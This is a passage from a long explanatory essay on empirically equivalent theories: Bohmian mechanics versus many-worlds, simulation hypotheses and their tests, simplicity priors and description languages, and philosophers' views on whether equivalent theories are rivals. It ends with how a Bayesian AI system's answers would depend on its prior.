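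In *Velocity of a Quantum Particle in a Classically Forbidden Region*, Beck, Goldstein and colleagues (2026) explain why the clock could fail inside the barrier. The wave there is a sum of two patterns, one with the same sign in both channels and one with opposite signs. The patterns cancel in the second channel at the start of the barrier. The opposite-sign pattern decays faster with distance, so the cancellation becomes less complete and the second channel's share grows. This growth reflects the difference between the two decay rates, not time spent travelling. Beck and colleagues derive this from Schrödinger's equation, so the objection also holds in standard quantum mechanics.

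In an updated version of their reply, Klaers and colleagues concede that Bohmian mechanics reproduces the measured densities. They dispute only whether its guiding rule describes how the particles really move. Over short distances, they say, the clock behaves the same way inside the barrier as outside, where the speeds it measures agree with the Bohmian ones. They also construct a different trajectory theory, in which particles enter the barrier at the measured speed, turn round at random points and return. This theory gives the same density as the standard theory for a single barrier.

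Once both sides accept that the predicted densities are the same, the camera images have a likelihood ratio of 1 and cannot count against Bohmian mechanics. The argument about whether v should be called "speed" may still persuade someone to prefer another guiding rule, but only on grounds of plausibility. The alternative theory makes the choice between rules look more arbitrary, because it shows that the same densities are compatible with particles almost at rest and with particles moving at thousands of kilometres per second.

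### Self-locating evidence

Another argument holds that ordinary measurements already support many-worlds. Before a fair spin measurement, many-worlds implies that somebody will certainly see "up", while collapse gives this a probability of one half. If the result is "up", and the evidence is that somebody sees "up", the odds in favour of many-worlds double. Twenty such measurements would raise even odds to about a million to one.

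The usual rebuttal is that the observer's evidence is *self-locating*: it includes the fact that they themselves see "up", not just that somebody does. Many-worlds with the Born rule gives that fact a probability of one half, as collapse does, so the odds don't change. The original argument also has unacceptable implications. "Down" would have doubled the odds too, so one could have raised them before looking. By the same reasoning, no results could ever count against a version of many-worlds that gave "up" a probability of 0.01, because it would also guarantee that somebody sees every possible series of results.

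Some people instead accept a general principle that favours theories with more observers in one's own situation. This principle favours many-worlds only if each branch counts as a full set of observers. If branches count in proportion to their squared amplitudes, they add up to one set, and many-worlds gets no advantage.

### What physicists believe

Gibney reports that Nature surveyed physicists' views in 2025 by emailing more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and inviting people at a centenary meeting to take part. It received 1,101 responses.

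| Favoured interpretation | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Copenhagen | 36% |
| Approaches that treat the quantum state as information | 17% |
| Many-worlds | 15% |
| Bohmian mechanics | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse, such as GRW | 4% |
| Relational quantum mechanics | 4% |

(The many-worlds option also mentioned a different interpretation, consistent histories, which Nature later said was a mistake. The remaining respondents chose other answers or none.)

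Only 24 percent thought their favourite interpretation was correct. Among those who chose Copenhagen, 29 percent thought the wavefunction represents something real and 63 percent thought it is only information, so even people who chose the same interpretation disagree about what collapse is. Copenhagen was less popular, at 20 percent, among those who had worked on the foundations or philosophy of quantum mechanics. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) broke the results down by career stage and found a mixture of views in every generation.

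Fewer than one in ten of the people contacted for the survey replied, and those who did may care more about the question than most physicists. The share of respondents favouring each interpretation is still good evidence that no argument from simplicity has convinced the profession. 58 percent of respondents expected experiments to help decide between the viable approaches. That is reasonable for physical collapse theories, but not for choosing between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics in equilibrium, which predict the same observations. Someone who used the survey's shares as priors would favour many-worlds over Bohmian mechanics by about 2 to 1, and no experiment could change those odds.

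## Simulation hypotheses

Our universe might be a program running on a computer in some other world. People use the name "simulation hypothesis" for at least three different claims, and only one of them is impossible to test by any experiment, although people often call the whole idea untestable.

### Perfect, flawed and diverging simulations

A *perfect* simulation is observationally equivalent to the same physics without a computer. (The philosopher David Chalmers argues that even in such a simulation, our world would not be an illusion.)

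In *What computer science has to say about the simulation hypothesis*, Wolpert (2024) explains why physicists can't easily dismiss this version. Most of them accept some form of the *physical Church–Turing thesis*, which holds that a big enough ordinary computer, given enough information about the present, could calculate the result of any future measurement. If the thesis is true, no experiment can rule out that a program produces everything we measure.

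A *flawed* simulation contains errors or shortcuts that its inhabitants could detect. The hypothesis that we live in one makes different predictions from ordinary physics, so evidence can change its odds.

A *diverging* simulation matches ordinary physics up to some date and then departs from it. Suppose its operators plan to rearrange the stars into a message on 1 January 2040. The data so far don't favour either this hypothesis or ordinary physics, but the two are not observationally equivalent, because an unchanged sky on 2 January 2040 would refute the simulation hypothesis. Hutter (2009), in *A Complete Theory of Everything (will be subjective)*, points out that one can construct a diverging variant of any model, as Goodman did for green emeralds. A simplicity prior usually gives such a variant less weight than the original, because its description must include the date and the change.

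A simulation that simply stops is a less obvious case, since nobody inside would see it stop. It still gives long sequences of observations a lower probability than ordinary physics does. If the operators have a 1 percent chance of switching it off each year, the probability that it lasts a century is 0.37, so a century of further observations would cut its odds by a factor of 2.7. (People disagree about whether survivors may treat their own survival as evidence.)

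### Looking for a grid

Physicists already simulate very small pieces of the universe. To calculate the effects of the strong nuclear force, they replace space and time with a grid of points less than a femtometre (10^(−15) metres) apart, in a box a few femtometres wide. Beane, Davoudi and Savage (2012), in *Constraints on the Universe as a Numerical Simulation*, note that the computing power required grows with the fifth power of the box's width. A box one micrometre wide, about the size of a cell, would therefore need roughly 10^41 times as much as the largest box they list, 5.8 femtometres wide. They extrapolate the growth of such calculations to simulations of whole universes, and ask what we would see if our universe were an early simulation that used a cubic grid and the method of calculation that needs the least computing power.

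A cubic grid has preferred directions. For a massless particle, Beane and colleagues give this relation between the energy E and the three components of momentum, where b is the spacing of the grid (in units that set the speed of light and the reduced Planck constant to 1):

sinh²(bE/2) = sin²(bk₁/2) + sin²(bk₂/2) + sin²(bk₃/2)

At a momentum of 1/b, a particle moving along the diagonal of the cubes has 2.7 percent more energy than one moving along an edge. At a hundredth of that momentum, the difference is about three parts in a million. Cosmic rays, the particles with the highest energies, are therefore the best place to look for the effect.

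Ordinary physics already predicts a limit on the energy of cosmic rays. According to *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026), protons above about 5 × 10^19 electronvolts lose energy in collisions with the microwave radiation that fills space. A grid with spacing b would also impose a maximum energy, of about 1/b. Cosmic rays reach energies near the ordinary limit, so the grid's maximum can't be much lower, and Beane and colleagues conclude that the spacing is at most about 10^(−27) metres. This is still tens of millions of times the Planck length, the scale at which physicists expect quantum effects of gravity to matter. If the spacing were close to 10^(−27) metres, the most energetic cosmic rays would arrive unevenly across the sky, in a pattern with the symmetry of a cube.

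Failing to find the pattern would rule out only coarse grids. Beane and colleagues concede that all but the earliest simulations would probably use better methods, which make a grid much harder to detect. They argue that simulators with finite resources must use a grid spacing above zero, so discovery always remains possible in principle. But as the spacing shrinks, detecting the grid can require more evidence than the inhabitants could collect.

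Finding the pattern would not prove that we live in a simulation either. A field with a preferred direction could also make physics depend on direction, though a cubic pattern would point more strongly to a grid. Even then, the grid could be natural. A natural grid and a simulated one with the same spacing and laws predict the same observations, so the discovery would not change the odds between them.

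Discovering a coarse cubic grid could still raise the probability of simulation overall. Suppose, for illustration, that a reasoner expects such a grid in one simulated universe out of ten, but in only one unsimulated universe out of a thousand. Discovering the grid would then multiply the odds of simulation by 100. The test is worth doing, but how strongly a grid would support the existence of programmers depends on those two expectations, and we have no sample of universes to check them against.

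### Claims that simulation is impossible

Faizal, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*, argue that the simulation hypothesis is "logically impossible rather than merely implausible". They treat the final theory of physics as a formal system, with a finite list of axioms and mechanical rules for deriving consequences. Kurt Gödel proved that any consistent system of this kind that includes basic arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Faizal and colleagues infer that a complete account of nature also needs a "truth predicate" that certifies such statements without following any algorithm. They hold that this predicate operates in nature and that a simulation, being an algorithm, would leave it out.

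Redden (2025), in *Provability vs. Execution*, replies that a limit on what one can prove about a system does not limit what a computer can run. His example is John Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on or off at each step according to how many of their neighbours are on. No program can determine for every starting pattern whether it will ever settle down. A computer can still calculate each next step, because that step doesn't depend on the answer. Showing that our universe can't run on a computer would require a physical process whose next step does depend on an answer that no algorithm can give, and nobody has found one. Wolpert adds that nobody can measure the physical properties that other researchers have linked to such uncomputable questions.

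Redden's objection succeeds because Gödel's theorem doesn't imply that nature contains a truth predicate. Faizal and colleagues defend that inference partly with the disputed claim that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no algorithm can reach. Even if they were right about our physics, they would have ruled out only simulations on ordinary computers. A world whose physics was also non-algorithmic might contain non-algorithmic computers.

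Vazza (2025), in *Astrophysical constraints on the simulation hypothesis for this Universe*, argues from physics instead of logic, using the connection between information and energy to conclude that it is "(nearly) impossible" that we live in a simulation. *Physicists Keep Refuting the Wrong Simulation Hypothesis*, by the writers of a published reply, accepts that a universe like ours can't simulate a similar one. But this does not rule out simulators whose universe has different laws and more energy available.

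Wolpert formally defined simulation in a paper published in the *Journal of Physics: Complexity* in December 2025. He divides a universe into a computer and everything else. One universe simulates another if, for every starting state of the second and every number of time steps, the first can be set up so that its computer eventually halts with the second's resulting state in its memory. He proves that this is possible whenever the first universe contains a universal computer and a computer program could calculate the second universe's evolution.

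The simulated universe can even be the one that contains the computer. One objection is that the simulation would then have to include the computer, which would contain another simulation, and so on without end. *Do we live in a [quantum] simulation?* (2022) uses an argument of this kind to conclude that nobody can simulate a universe from within. Wolpert answers with Kleene's second recursion theorem, which shows that a program can be written to work on its own code. The computer therefore doesn't need to store endless nested copies in advance. It calculates the state of its universe at a chosen time, including its own state, but finishes only after that time has passed.

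These proofs apply to universes, or simplified portions of them, that change in discrete steps by computable rules. They also assume the computer can keep adding memory. Wolpert doesn't consider whether our physics permits such a machine, so shortages of memory or energy could still make self-simulation impossible in our universe. The Santa Fe Institute's *New mathematical framework reshapes debate over simulation hypothesis* (2025) says the work offers no experimental tests or predictions.

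A philosophical objection would remain even with unlimited computing power. In *Universe creation on a computer*, McCabe argues that a digital simulation is only a physical process in the computer's components and does not create the universe it represents, so nobody could live inside it. If he is right, we are not in a simulation, even a perfect one. No measurement in our universe could establish this, but the argument can still change the odds we assign to theories that predict the same observations.

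### Bostrom's argument from counting people

The best-known case for taking simulations seriously, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom published in 2003, involves no description lengths. Suppose that a fraction p of civilisations like ours eventually run detailed simulations of people like their ancestors, and that each of these civilisations runs N simulations on average. If each simulation contains as many people as the original history did, the simulated share of all such people is

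pN / (pN + 1)

If only one civilisation in 10,000 runs simulations of people like us, but each of those runs a million, there are 100 simulations for every civilisation, and about 99 percent of people with experiences like ours are simulated. Bostrom concludes that at least one of three things is true, though his argument does not show which: almost no civilisations like ours survive long enough to run such simulations, almost none of the survivors choose to run many, or we are almost certainly in a simulation.

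Bostrom's argument assumes that a computer can produce conscious experience, which McCabe's objection would rule out. It also assumes that there is enough computing power. Bostrom estimated that simulating all human thought so far would take 10^33 to 10^36 operations, and that a computer with the mass of a planet could perform 10^42 per second. The simulations would calculate only enough detail to keep their inhabitants from noticing anything wrong, rather than every particle. Physical limits like Vazza's matter more to this argument than to simulation in general, because Bostrom estimates what is feasible from the physics we know.

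In the final step of his argument, Bostrom holds that people who can't tell from their experiences whether they are simulated should set their probability of being simulated equal to the simulated share of such people. If a world has 100 simulated people for each unsimulated one, all with the same kinds of experience, this rule gives each person odds of 100 to 1 of being simulated. The odds come only from the rule, because "I am simulated" and "I am not" give the same probability to everything the person sees.

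Data can still affect the result by changing beliefs about p and N. If our descendants began to run ancestor simulations, worlds with many simulated people would become more probable, and so would the claim that we are among them.

Wolpert objects that many philosophers assume a uniform distribution over possible universes, but there are infinitely many of them, so no such distribution exists. Bostrom's argument avoids this problem if it counts a finite number of people in a single world. *Applications of Algorithmic Probability to the Philosophy of Mind* (2014) calls this kind of counting naive and proposes weights based on program length instead.

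### Why the observer's location takes bits

Comparing simulations by description length requires deciding what the description must include. Hutter shows that a world's laws and starting conditions are not enough. A very short program can print the counting numbers in binary, one after another (1, 10, 11, 100, 101 and so on), and this sequence eventually contains every finite string of bits. If a finite string can record our universe, the sequence contains that record. By length alone, this program would rank above every theory in physics, yet it predicts nothing, because it doesn't specify where in the sequence we are. Specifying the place takes about as many bits as the record itself.

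Hutter therefore measures a theory by the total length of the descriptions of its starting conditions, its laws, and the observer's location. Many-worlds was measured the same way, by including the length of a branch's address. For ordinary cosmology, the observer's location adds little length. He estimates that about 3 × 10^22 stars have ever existed, so it takes 75 bits to pick out the Sun. Picking out the Earth takes 3 more bits and one living person another 33, for a total of 111.

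His rule also deals with a program that runs every possible program and so contains every computable universe. Finding our universe in its output requires specifying which program generates it, and that takes as many bits as describing our physics directly. Counting those bits makes the program that runs everything slightly longer than the direct theory, instead of much shorter.

### The host-world calculation

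Call the world that contains the computer the *host*. Suppose the shortest direct description of our physics takes 500 bits. The host has simpler laws, which take 300 bits, and it takes 150 bits to locate our simulation within it. Both theories then need the same further bits to locate one person in our universe, so those cancel. In a second language, the host's laws take 380 bits and the other lengths stay the same. (All these lengths are invented.)

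| | First language | Second language |
|---|---|---|
| Direct physics | 500 bits | 500 bits |
| Laws of the host | 300 bits | 380 bits |
| Location of our simulation in the host | 150 bits | 150 bits |
| Simulation in total | 450 bits | 530 bits |
| Prior odds | 2^50 to 1 for simulation | 2^30 to 1 for direct physics |

If the simulation is perfect, no amount of data changes these odds. In the first language they are about 10^15 to 1 that we are simulated, and in the second about a billion to 1 that we are not.

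Without the 150 bits for location, the host theory would have the shorter description in both languages. With location included, it is shorter only if the host's history allows our simulation's location to be specified in few bits. In the first language, the host's laws are 200 bits shorter than ours, so the location must take fewer than 200 bits. A host that ran programs at random would rarely meet this condition, but one whose inhabitants had a special interest in universes like ours might.

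The number of simulations also matters. If the host ran 1,024 times as many copies of our universe, scattered at random through the same space, locating one would take about ten fewer bits, and the odds of simulation would rise by a factor of about a thousand. Bostrom's rule instead compares the number of simulated people with the number of unsimulated people. It ignores how long a description their physics needs, so changing the description language wouldn't affect his odds within a given world.

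For perfect simulations, an 80-bit change of language reverses the ranking in the table, and no later observation can correct it. Hutter is therefore too optimistic about these cases when he says that the details of the universal machine don't matter. He suggests that comparing program lengths is a "quantitative objective way to decide between theories" that so far make the same predictions, but real lengths would also be hard to establish. He guesses that a program for known physics would fill about 20,000 bytes, and that the shortest version might be a tenth of that, or 16,000 bits. The 80 bits would be half a percent of this, and nobody has even a rough estimate of a host's length.

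### Hosts that run for a very long time

A simplicity prior penalises programs for their length but not for their running time. The Game of Life has extremely short rules and can run any computation, given a suitable starting pattern, so in principle it could simulate our physics. If some simple starting pattern eventually produced such a simulation, perhaps after an enormous number of steps, and if the simulation were easy to locate, the prior could make us almost certain that we live inside a Game of Life. This hypothesis would predict our observations as well as ordinary physics does, but that would be no reason to believe that a two-dimensional grid of cells exists beyond our own world.

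A *speed prior* can avoid this conclusion because it also penalises running time, for example by one bit for each doubling. If the host took 10^60 times as many steps as direct physics to produce our observations, its penalty would be about 199 bits larger, and direct physics would rank higher in both languages. Penalising time is still a choice, however, and no observation can show whether it ranks a perfect simulation and direct physics correctly, because both predict the same observations.

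The host's inhabitants could also cause false predictions. If they know that their world has a short description and that reasoners elsewhere use a simplicity prior, they might run simulations that match those reasoners' observations up to a chosen date and then diverge, to influence what the reasoners expect. The date would not lengthen the description, because the host's laws and starting conditions already determine what its inhabitants do. Given the description lengths in the table, a reasoner who used the first language would be almost certain that the world was about to change, while one who used the second would expect it to continue as before. If the date passed without a change, that would refute the diverging simulation for both reasoners.

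## Whether equivalent theories are rivals or one theory

The host-world calculation gave odds of 10^15 to 1 in favor of our being in a perfect simulation when done in one language, and a billion to 1 against when done in the other. These odds mean something only if "we are in a perfect simulation" and "we are not" are different claims about the world. Some philosophers hold that theories make the same claim if they agree on every possible observation. Others think such theories make different claims, but disagree about whether anyone should believe one over another.

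### One theory in different words

In the 1920s the philosopher Hans Reichenbach distinguished two kinds of simplicity. A physicist plotting measurements draws a smooth curve through them rather than one that swings up and down between the points. Both curves fit the data, but they predict different results for new measurements. Reichenbach called the smooth curve's advantage *inductive simplicity*. It bears on truth because the physicist expects the smooth curve to predict better, and further measurements can test this.

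*Descriptive simplicity* is only a matter of convenience. Metric units make calculations easier than yards and inches, but a length in metres is no truer than the same length in yards. Reichenbach held that theories which agree on all observable facts differ only in this way. He applied this to the choice of which body to call "at rest", and concluded that Copernicus was wrong to treat that choice as a question of truth. If Reichenbach is right, two equivalent theories are two ways of writing one theory, so it is a mistake to divide a simplicity prior's weight between them, and only their total weight is meaningful.

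This view assumes that a claim's meaning depends on the observations that would confirm it, an idea most philosophers have since given up. Yudkowsky's *The Fabric of Real Things* gives a counterexample, the claim that on 22 March 2003 the particles at the centre of the Sun briefly arranged themselves into a chocolate cake. Nobody will ever test this claim, but it is still meaningful and false. The example works well against anyone who limits meaning to what people can check. It is weaker against Reichenbach's claim about equivalent theories, because a detector at the centre of the Sun could in principle have registered the cake.

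Spekkens (2019), in *The ontological identity of empirical indiscernibles*, defends a related principle without relying on that theory of meaning. He argues that if a theory implies that two situations differ physically, but that nobody could tell them apart even in principle, physicists should replace it with a theory in which they are the same situation. He traces this principle to Gottfried Leibniz, who argued against absolute space in letters to Newton's ally Samuel Clarke.

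Spekkens argues that Einstein used this principle repeatedly. In the electrodynamics of 1905, a magnet moving past a stationary coil created an electric field, which drove a current. If the coil moved past a stationary magnet, there was no electric field, and a different force drove the current. The current was the same in both cases. Einstein took this as a reason to drop absolute rest from the theory and keep only relative motion.

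Spekkens argues that the older theory was meaningful but explained the facts badly. In his view, when nobody can distinguish two situations, the best explanation is that they are the same situation. He quotes Henri Poincaré's story of a night in which everything grows a thousand times larger, including the rulers and the sleepers. Nobody notices a difference in the morning, which Poincaré explains by saying that nothing happened.

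The principle still allows hidden things that explain what people see. Spekkens imagines prisoners who see only shadows on a cave wall. One suggests that solid objects cast them. Another adds that each object has a colour, which makes no difference to its shadow. The principle allows the objects' shapes, because they explain the shadows, but not their colours.

The philosopher Tim Maudlin replies that what exists doesn't depend on what humans can observe, so there may be real properties that no one can observe. Spekkens answers that he means limits that the laws of physics place on every possible observer, whatever their senses or technology. This clarifies which limits he means, but it doesn't show that a world can't contain facts that its laws make impossible to observe.

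The success of the new predictions made by Einstein's general relativity is evidence that the principle helps physicists find good theories, but not evidence about which of two equivalent theories is true. Hendrik Lorentz's version of electrodynamics kept a state of absolute rest that no experiment could detect, and its predictions matched those of special relativity.

Spekkens also limits the principle to differences within a single theory. The principle counts against Newton's absolute velocity, and against Bohmian mechanics, which has an undetectable rest frame and many versions that no data can distinguish. The one defence he allows Bohmians is to look for experiments that could distinguish the versions, as Valentini does. But the principle does not imply that Bohmian mechanics and many-worlds are the same theory.

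The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* points out that a formulation that keeps what the rivals share and drops the rest may not exist. Newton's mechanics lacked one for a long time. Einstein thought that absolute space had been the only workable choice in Newton's time, although Leibniz's doubts later turned out to be justified. Physicists now have a version of Newton's mechanics that keeps absolute acceleration but not absolute velocity.

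Chalmers applies a similar idea to perfect simulations, but does not go as far as Reichenbach. He argues that if we live in one, tables and electrons still exist, and consist of computation in the computer running it. Physics describes how things are arranged and how they affect one another, and a perfect simulation preserves both. Nearly all our ordinary beliefs are therefore true whether or not we are simulated. But only the simulation hypothesis implies a computer outside our universe, so it still makes a different claim from the hypothesis that we are not simulated.

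McCabe's objection that a simulation is only a process in a computer's components also applies here. Chalmers answers that those components affect one another in the same pattern as the particles they represent, but this persuades only people who already think the pattern is all that matters.

John Worrall starts from a similar point and draws the stronger conclusion that empirically equivalent theories are "cognitively indistinguishable". He argues this in *Underdetermination, realism and empirical equivalence*, which defends *structural realism*, the view that science can reveal the structure of the world but not the nature of the things in it.

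### Translation without loss

If two theories are the same theory in different words, it should be possible to translate each into the other. Logicians have a precise version of this test. Two theories pass if one can define all the terms of each in the terms of the other, so that

1. every claim that follows from either theory translates into a claim that follows from the other, and
2. translating a claim there and back gives a claim equivalent to the original.

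Masses in kilograms can easily be converted to pounds and back without loss. A pound is exactly 0.45359237 kilograms, so dividing by that number converts kilograms to pounds, and multiplying by it converts pounds to kilograms. If mass is measured in pounds and the unit of force stays the same, Newton's law that force equals mass times acceleration becomes "force equals 0.45359237 times mass times acceleration".

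That number has eight digits, which take about 26 bits to write down. A simplicity prior that treated the two versions of the law as rivals would therefore favour kilograms by about 67 million to 1. In a language with pounds built in, it would favour pounds by similar odds, so the preference reflects the units built into the language rather than any fact about mass.

Quine proposed a test of this kind in 1975. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits his paper with first raising the prospect of equivalent theories of the whole world. He imagined exchanging the words "electron" and "molecule" throughout physics. In the new version, molecules are parts of electrons, which contradicts the old version even though only the labels have changed. Quine therefore counted two formulations as one theory if they are empirically equivalent and redefining the terms of one can make it logically equivalent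 to the other.

Newtonian theories of a resting universe and a drifting one count as the same theory under Quine's test, because shifting the zero point of absolute velocity turns one into the other without changing the laws.

Newton could object that by "rest" he meant rest in absolute space, and that a drifting universe is not at rest, whatever it is called. The test compares only the pattern of claims and ignores what the words refer to. That seems right for exchanging "electron" and "molecule", which obviously changes only the labels. For absolute velocity, it assumes an answer to the question Newton and Leibniz disagreed about.

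Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics are even harder to classify as rivals or one theory. Both include a wavefunction that always follows Schrödinger's equation, so whatever many-worlds implies about the wavefunction also holds in Bohmian mechanics. Translating Bohmian mechanics into many-worlds is difficult because Bohmian mechanics also gives every particle an exact position.

Positions can't be defined from the wavefunction if two situations can have the same wavefunction and different positions. In Bohmian mechanics, atoms with the same wavefunction can start in different places and go different ways in the spin measurement, so the two theories fail the test.

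A defender of equivalence can add a term to many-worlds for the speaker's own branch. "The atom went up" then becomes "the atom went up in our branch", and every measurement result has a translation. The exact paths still can't be translated, because atoms that start at many points in the upper half of the wave end up in the same branch. Many Bohmian histories therefore share one translation, and you can't recover the original history from it.

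People who reject the cave prisoner's colours may say that exact paths are surplus too, so losing them doesn't matter. But many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics also seem to disagree about who exists. According to many-worlds, the other branch contains a person who saw the atom go down. Bohmian mechanics has the same pattern in its empty wave, but Bohmians deny that the pattern is a person, because they hold that people consist of particles. Deutsch and others reply that anything with the structure and behaviour of a person is a person, so Bohmian mechanics is many-worlds with particles added. No formal test can settle what counts as a person, and whether countless other people exist is not a matter of wording.

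Quine believed that our theory of the world has alternatives that predict the same observations but that no redefinition of terms would reconcile with it. He wavered between calling both theories true, because an empiricist has no evidence against either, and calling only his own true and rejecting the other, because nobody can judge theories from a standpoint outside all of them. He eventually thought the choice mattered little, since one can switch between the theories for a fresh perspective but can use only one at a time.

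Neither attitude gives odds for one theory over the other. If both theories are true, one can become more probable without the other becoming less so. If people keep the theory they already hold, their choice depends on which they learned first, so a physicist brought up on Bohmian mechanics would be as entitled to keep it as a colleague brought up on many-worlds would be to keep that.

### Simplicity as a guide to the unseen

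Yudkowsky treats equivalent theories as rivals and thinks people can have good reasons to prefer one. In *Belief in the Implied Invisible*, he imagines sending a photon into the empty space between clusters of galaxies. Like his spaceship, it will eventually cross the *cosmological horizon*, the distance beyond which it can never affect us again. He concludes that both continue to exist, because their disappearance would violate conservation of energy and require an extra law.

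He calls the distant photon an *implied* invisible, because its survival follows from laws that the evidence supports. An *additional* invisible is something unseen that the laws do not imply, such as a speck of dust that someone believes, for no reason, the photon hit on its way.

This question can affect people's decisions, though one commenter saw no point in arguing about it because nobody's expectations of their own experience depend on it. Suppose the spaceship will found a colony whose members will live happily but can never send a message back. People who care about the colonists have a reason to launch the ship only if they think it will still exist after contact ends.

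His conclusion about the ship is right, but the case doesn't show that simplicity can rank observationally equivalent theories, because the two theories predict different experiences for the crew. We have tested the relevant laws on our side of the horizon, and applying them on the other side is ordinary induction.

The vanishing theory also has to specify whose horizon matters. Another commenter asked whether people on the ship should worry that the Earth will "blip out of existence" behind them. The ship disappears if the theory uses the Earth's horizon, but the Earth disappears if it uses the ship's. A law that singles out one horizon is suspicious in a way that Bohmian mechanics, for example, is not.

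The argument has some force against collapse. Schrödinger's equation has passed many tests on small systems, and if it also holds for large ones, the other branches are implied invisibles. Applying the equation to large systems is still an extrapolation, which experiments can check.

Many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics both follow the Schrödinger equation without exception and keep the same branches of the wavefunction, so neither feature favours many-worlds. Bohmian mechanics adds particles that the equation doesn't imply, but Bohmians regard particle positions as the most visible thing in physics, since detectors show them. Many-worlds also needs a claim that the equation doesn't imply, namely that patterns in a wavefunction can be people.

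Yudkowsky advises leaving the probability of additional invisibles at its prior value. That value depends on the description language in the cases of Bohmian particles, a host computer and Newton's absolute velocity, so applying his rule still requires choosing a language.

In *The Material Theory of Induction*, the philosopher John Norton doubts that simplicity is ever evidence by itself. He argues that a good appeal to simplicity is shorthand for background facts. For example, people use what they know about birds to explain footprints on a beach. They assume that one bird made a line of left and right footprints, not two one-legged birds hopping in step. But if tracks cover the whole beach, they assume a flock made them, although one very active bird would be a simpler cause.

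Norton's account explains why we should believe in the distant photon, since we know a great deal about how light behaves. But we have no sample of universes to show how many contain Bohmian particles, so the account gives no basis for ranking equivalent theories.

Yudkowsky can reply that long theories, as a group, have to share a limited amount of probability. That is true, but the total stays the same if one swaps the weights of two particular theories, as with the paired programs, so the limit doesn't determine which of the two should have more.

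### Withholding belief

Van Fraassen accepts that equivalent theories are different claims and sees no need to believe any of them. On his view, *constructive empiricism*, science aims for theories that are *empirically adequate*, meaning that everything they imply about observable things is true. A scientist can rely on a theory's predictions without believing what it implies about unobservable things. Equivalent theories are either all adequate or all inadequate, so the scientist never has to choose between them.

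In the earlier example, data that favoured the A class 100 to 1 left A1 with a probability of 0.792 and the class as a whole with 0.990. Believing only what the class predicts, rather than A1 itself, therefore reduces the risk of error from 21 percent to 1 percent without making forecasts worse.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics object that the same caution should stop van Fraassen from trusting predictions about the future, because every theory has rivals that fit all past data but make different predictions. He answers that anyone who wants to use a theory has to take that risk, but that taking it is no reason to take a larger one.

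Most philosophers of science still ask why we should believe as little as possible rather than as much as the evidence supports. This is a good objection to van Fraassen's doubts about atoms, since the evidence for atoms is strong and most theories without them make worse predictions. But it doesn't apply when two theories predict the same observations, because the evidence doesn't favor either. So one can agree with van Fraassen about equivalent theories and still believe in atoms.

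Van Fraassen would also agree with Yudkowsky about the spaceship. He counts a thing as observable if people could see it with their own eyes from the right place, so the spaceship qualifies even if nobody on Earth can ever reach that place again.

Withholding belief is easiest when the disputed claim can be left out. Physicists can keep Newton's laws and say nothing about the velocity of the universe as a whole. But if they leave out everything on which many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics disagree, they still have Schrödinger's equation and the Born rule, but lose the explanation of why an observer sees a single result, which both theories were meant to provide. Van Fraassen can reply that science doesn't need this explanation as long as its predictions come true.

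A Bayesian with a single exact prior has to divide the 0.990 between A1 and A2, and an even split is as definite an opinion as any other. Van Fraassen avoids having to choose a split by allowing a credence to be an interval.

### Whether equivalence lasts

The philosophers Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin argued in 1991 that this debate gives equivalence too much importance. The auxiliary assumptions that Duhem emphasised, about instruments and surroundings, change as science advances, and new instruments make more of the world observable. Later discoveries may therefore allow scientists to tell apart two theories that seem equivalent now.

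*Background Theories and Total Science* (Magnus, 2005) gives the example of Copernicus's argument that the sea is curved because people on shore can still see a ship's mast after its hull has disappeared. The argument assumes that light travels in straight lines. If the Earth were flat and light sagged towards the ground, the sea would also hide the hull first. Once physicists know from other experiments how light travels, the two theories no longer fit the observation equally well.

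John Earman replied with a dilemma, which Magnus sets out. Suppose a new assumption X separates two theories. If X is open to question, physicists are comparing the first theory plus X with the second theory plus X, which is a different choice. If they treat X as beyond question, they are being dogmatic, because X also goes beyond the evidence. Carl Hoefer and Alexander Rosenberg concluded in 1994 that equivalence should concern theories of the entire world, which already include all their auxiliary assumptions and so leave none to change.

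Magnus thinks that such a "Total Science" is a fiction. Scientists never choose between two of them, because they always take some things for granted while questioning others. Their beliefs may not even be consistent, as when someone accepts both relativity and quantum mechanics. And if a Total Science includes all the data, no evidence remains outside it to compare it with.

There are good reasons to doubt that most working theories have exact equivalents. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the convincing examples all come from highly mathematical science. Earman gives two examples. Physicists can describe Newtonian gravity either as a force or as curvature of spacetime, and general relativity allows universes with different overall shapes that even an observer who lived forever could not tell apart. Many philosophers would rather wait until someone produces a rival theory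 than suspend belief because one might exist.

Solomonoff's method compares theories of the entire world. Each hypothesis is a complete program that assigns a probability to every sequence of observations. The data are not part of the program, so one can use Bayes' rule to compare the program with them. New instruments can't distinguish a perfect simulation from direct physics, because the simulation includes the instruments and produces the same readings on them.

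Laudan and Leplin also argued that two theories with the same observable consequences can have different amounts of support. The magnetism of old rocks supports continental drift, which implies that regions of the Earth once had different climates. The magnetism therefore also supports this claim about climates, even though the claim by itself implies nothing about magnetism. In the same way, evidence for a general theory could support one of two equivalent theories and not the other, if the general theory implies only that one.

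Suppose A1 and A2 have the same observable consequences and are equally probable. Half of A1's probability comes from a general theory T that implies A1, and A2 is incompatible with T. T then has a weight of 0.25, A1 without T has 0.25, and A2 has 0.5. If data arrive that are ten times as probable if T is true as if it is false, these weights change to the ratio 2.5 to 0.25 to 0.5, and the odds become 5.5 to 1 in favour of A1.

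A1 gives the new data 5.5 times the probability that A2 does, because A1 makes T more likely. The two theories logically entail the same observations, but they are not observationally equivalent in the strict sense, which requires them to give every observation the same probability. The proof that evidence never changes the odds between observationally equivalent theories therefore doesn't apply to them.

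## What an AI trained to match the Bayesian posterior would answer

A person can decline to choose between many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics, but an AI system built to return a probability for any statement has to produce a number when a user asks whether many-worlds is true. If the system uses a simplicity prior, that number depends on the description language its designers chose.

### Distributions, programs and sentences

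Whether a Bayesian system distinguishes between equivalent theories depends on what it assigns weights to. If it assigns them to probability distributions over observations, many-worlds and Bohmian mechanics in equilibrium share a single weight because they give the same distribution, and the system doesn't represent the difference between them.

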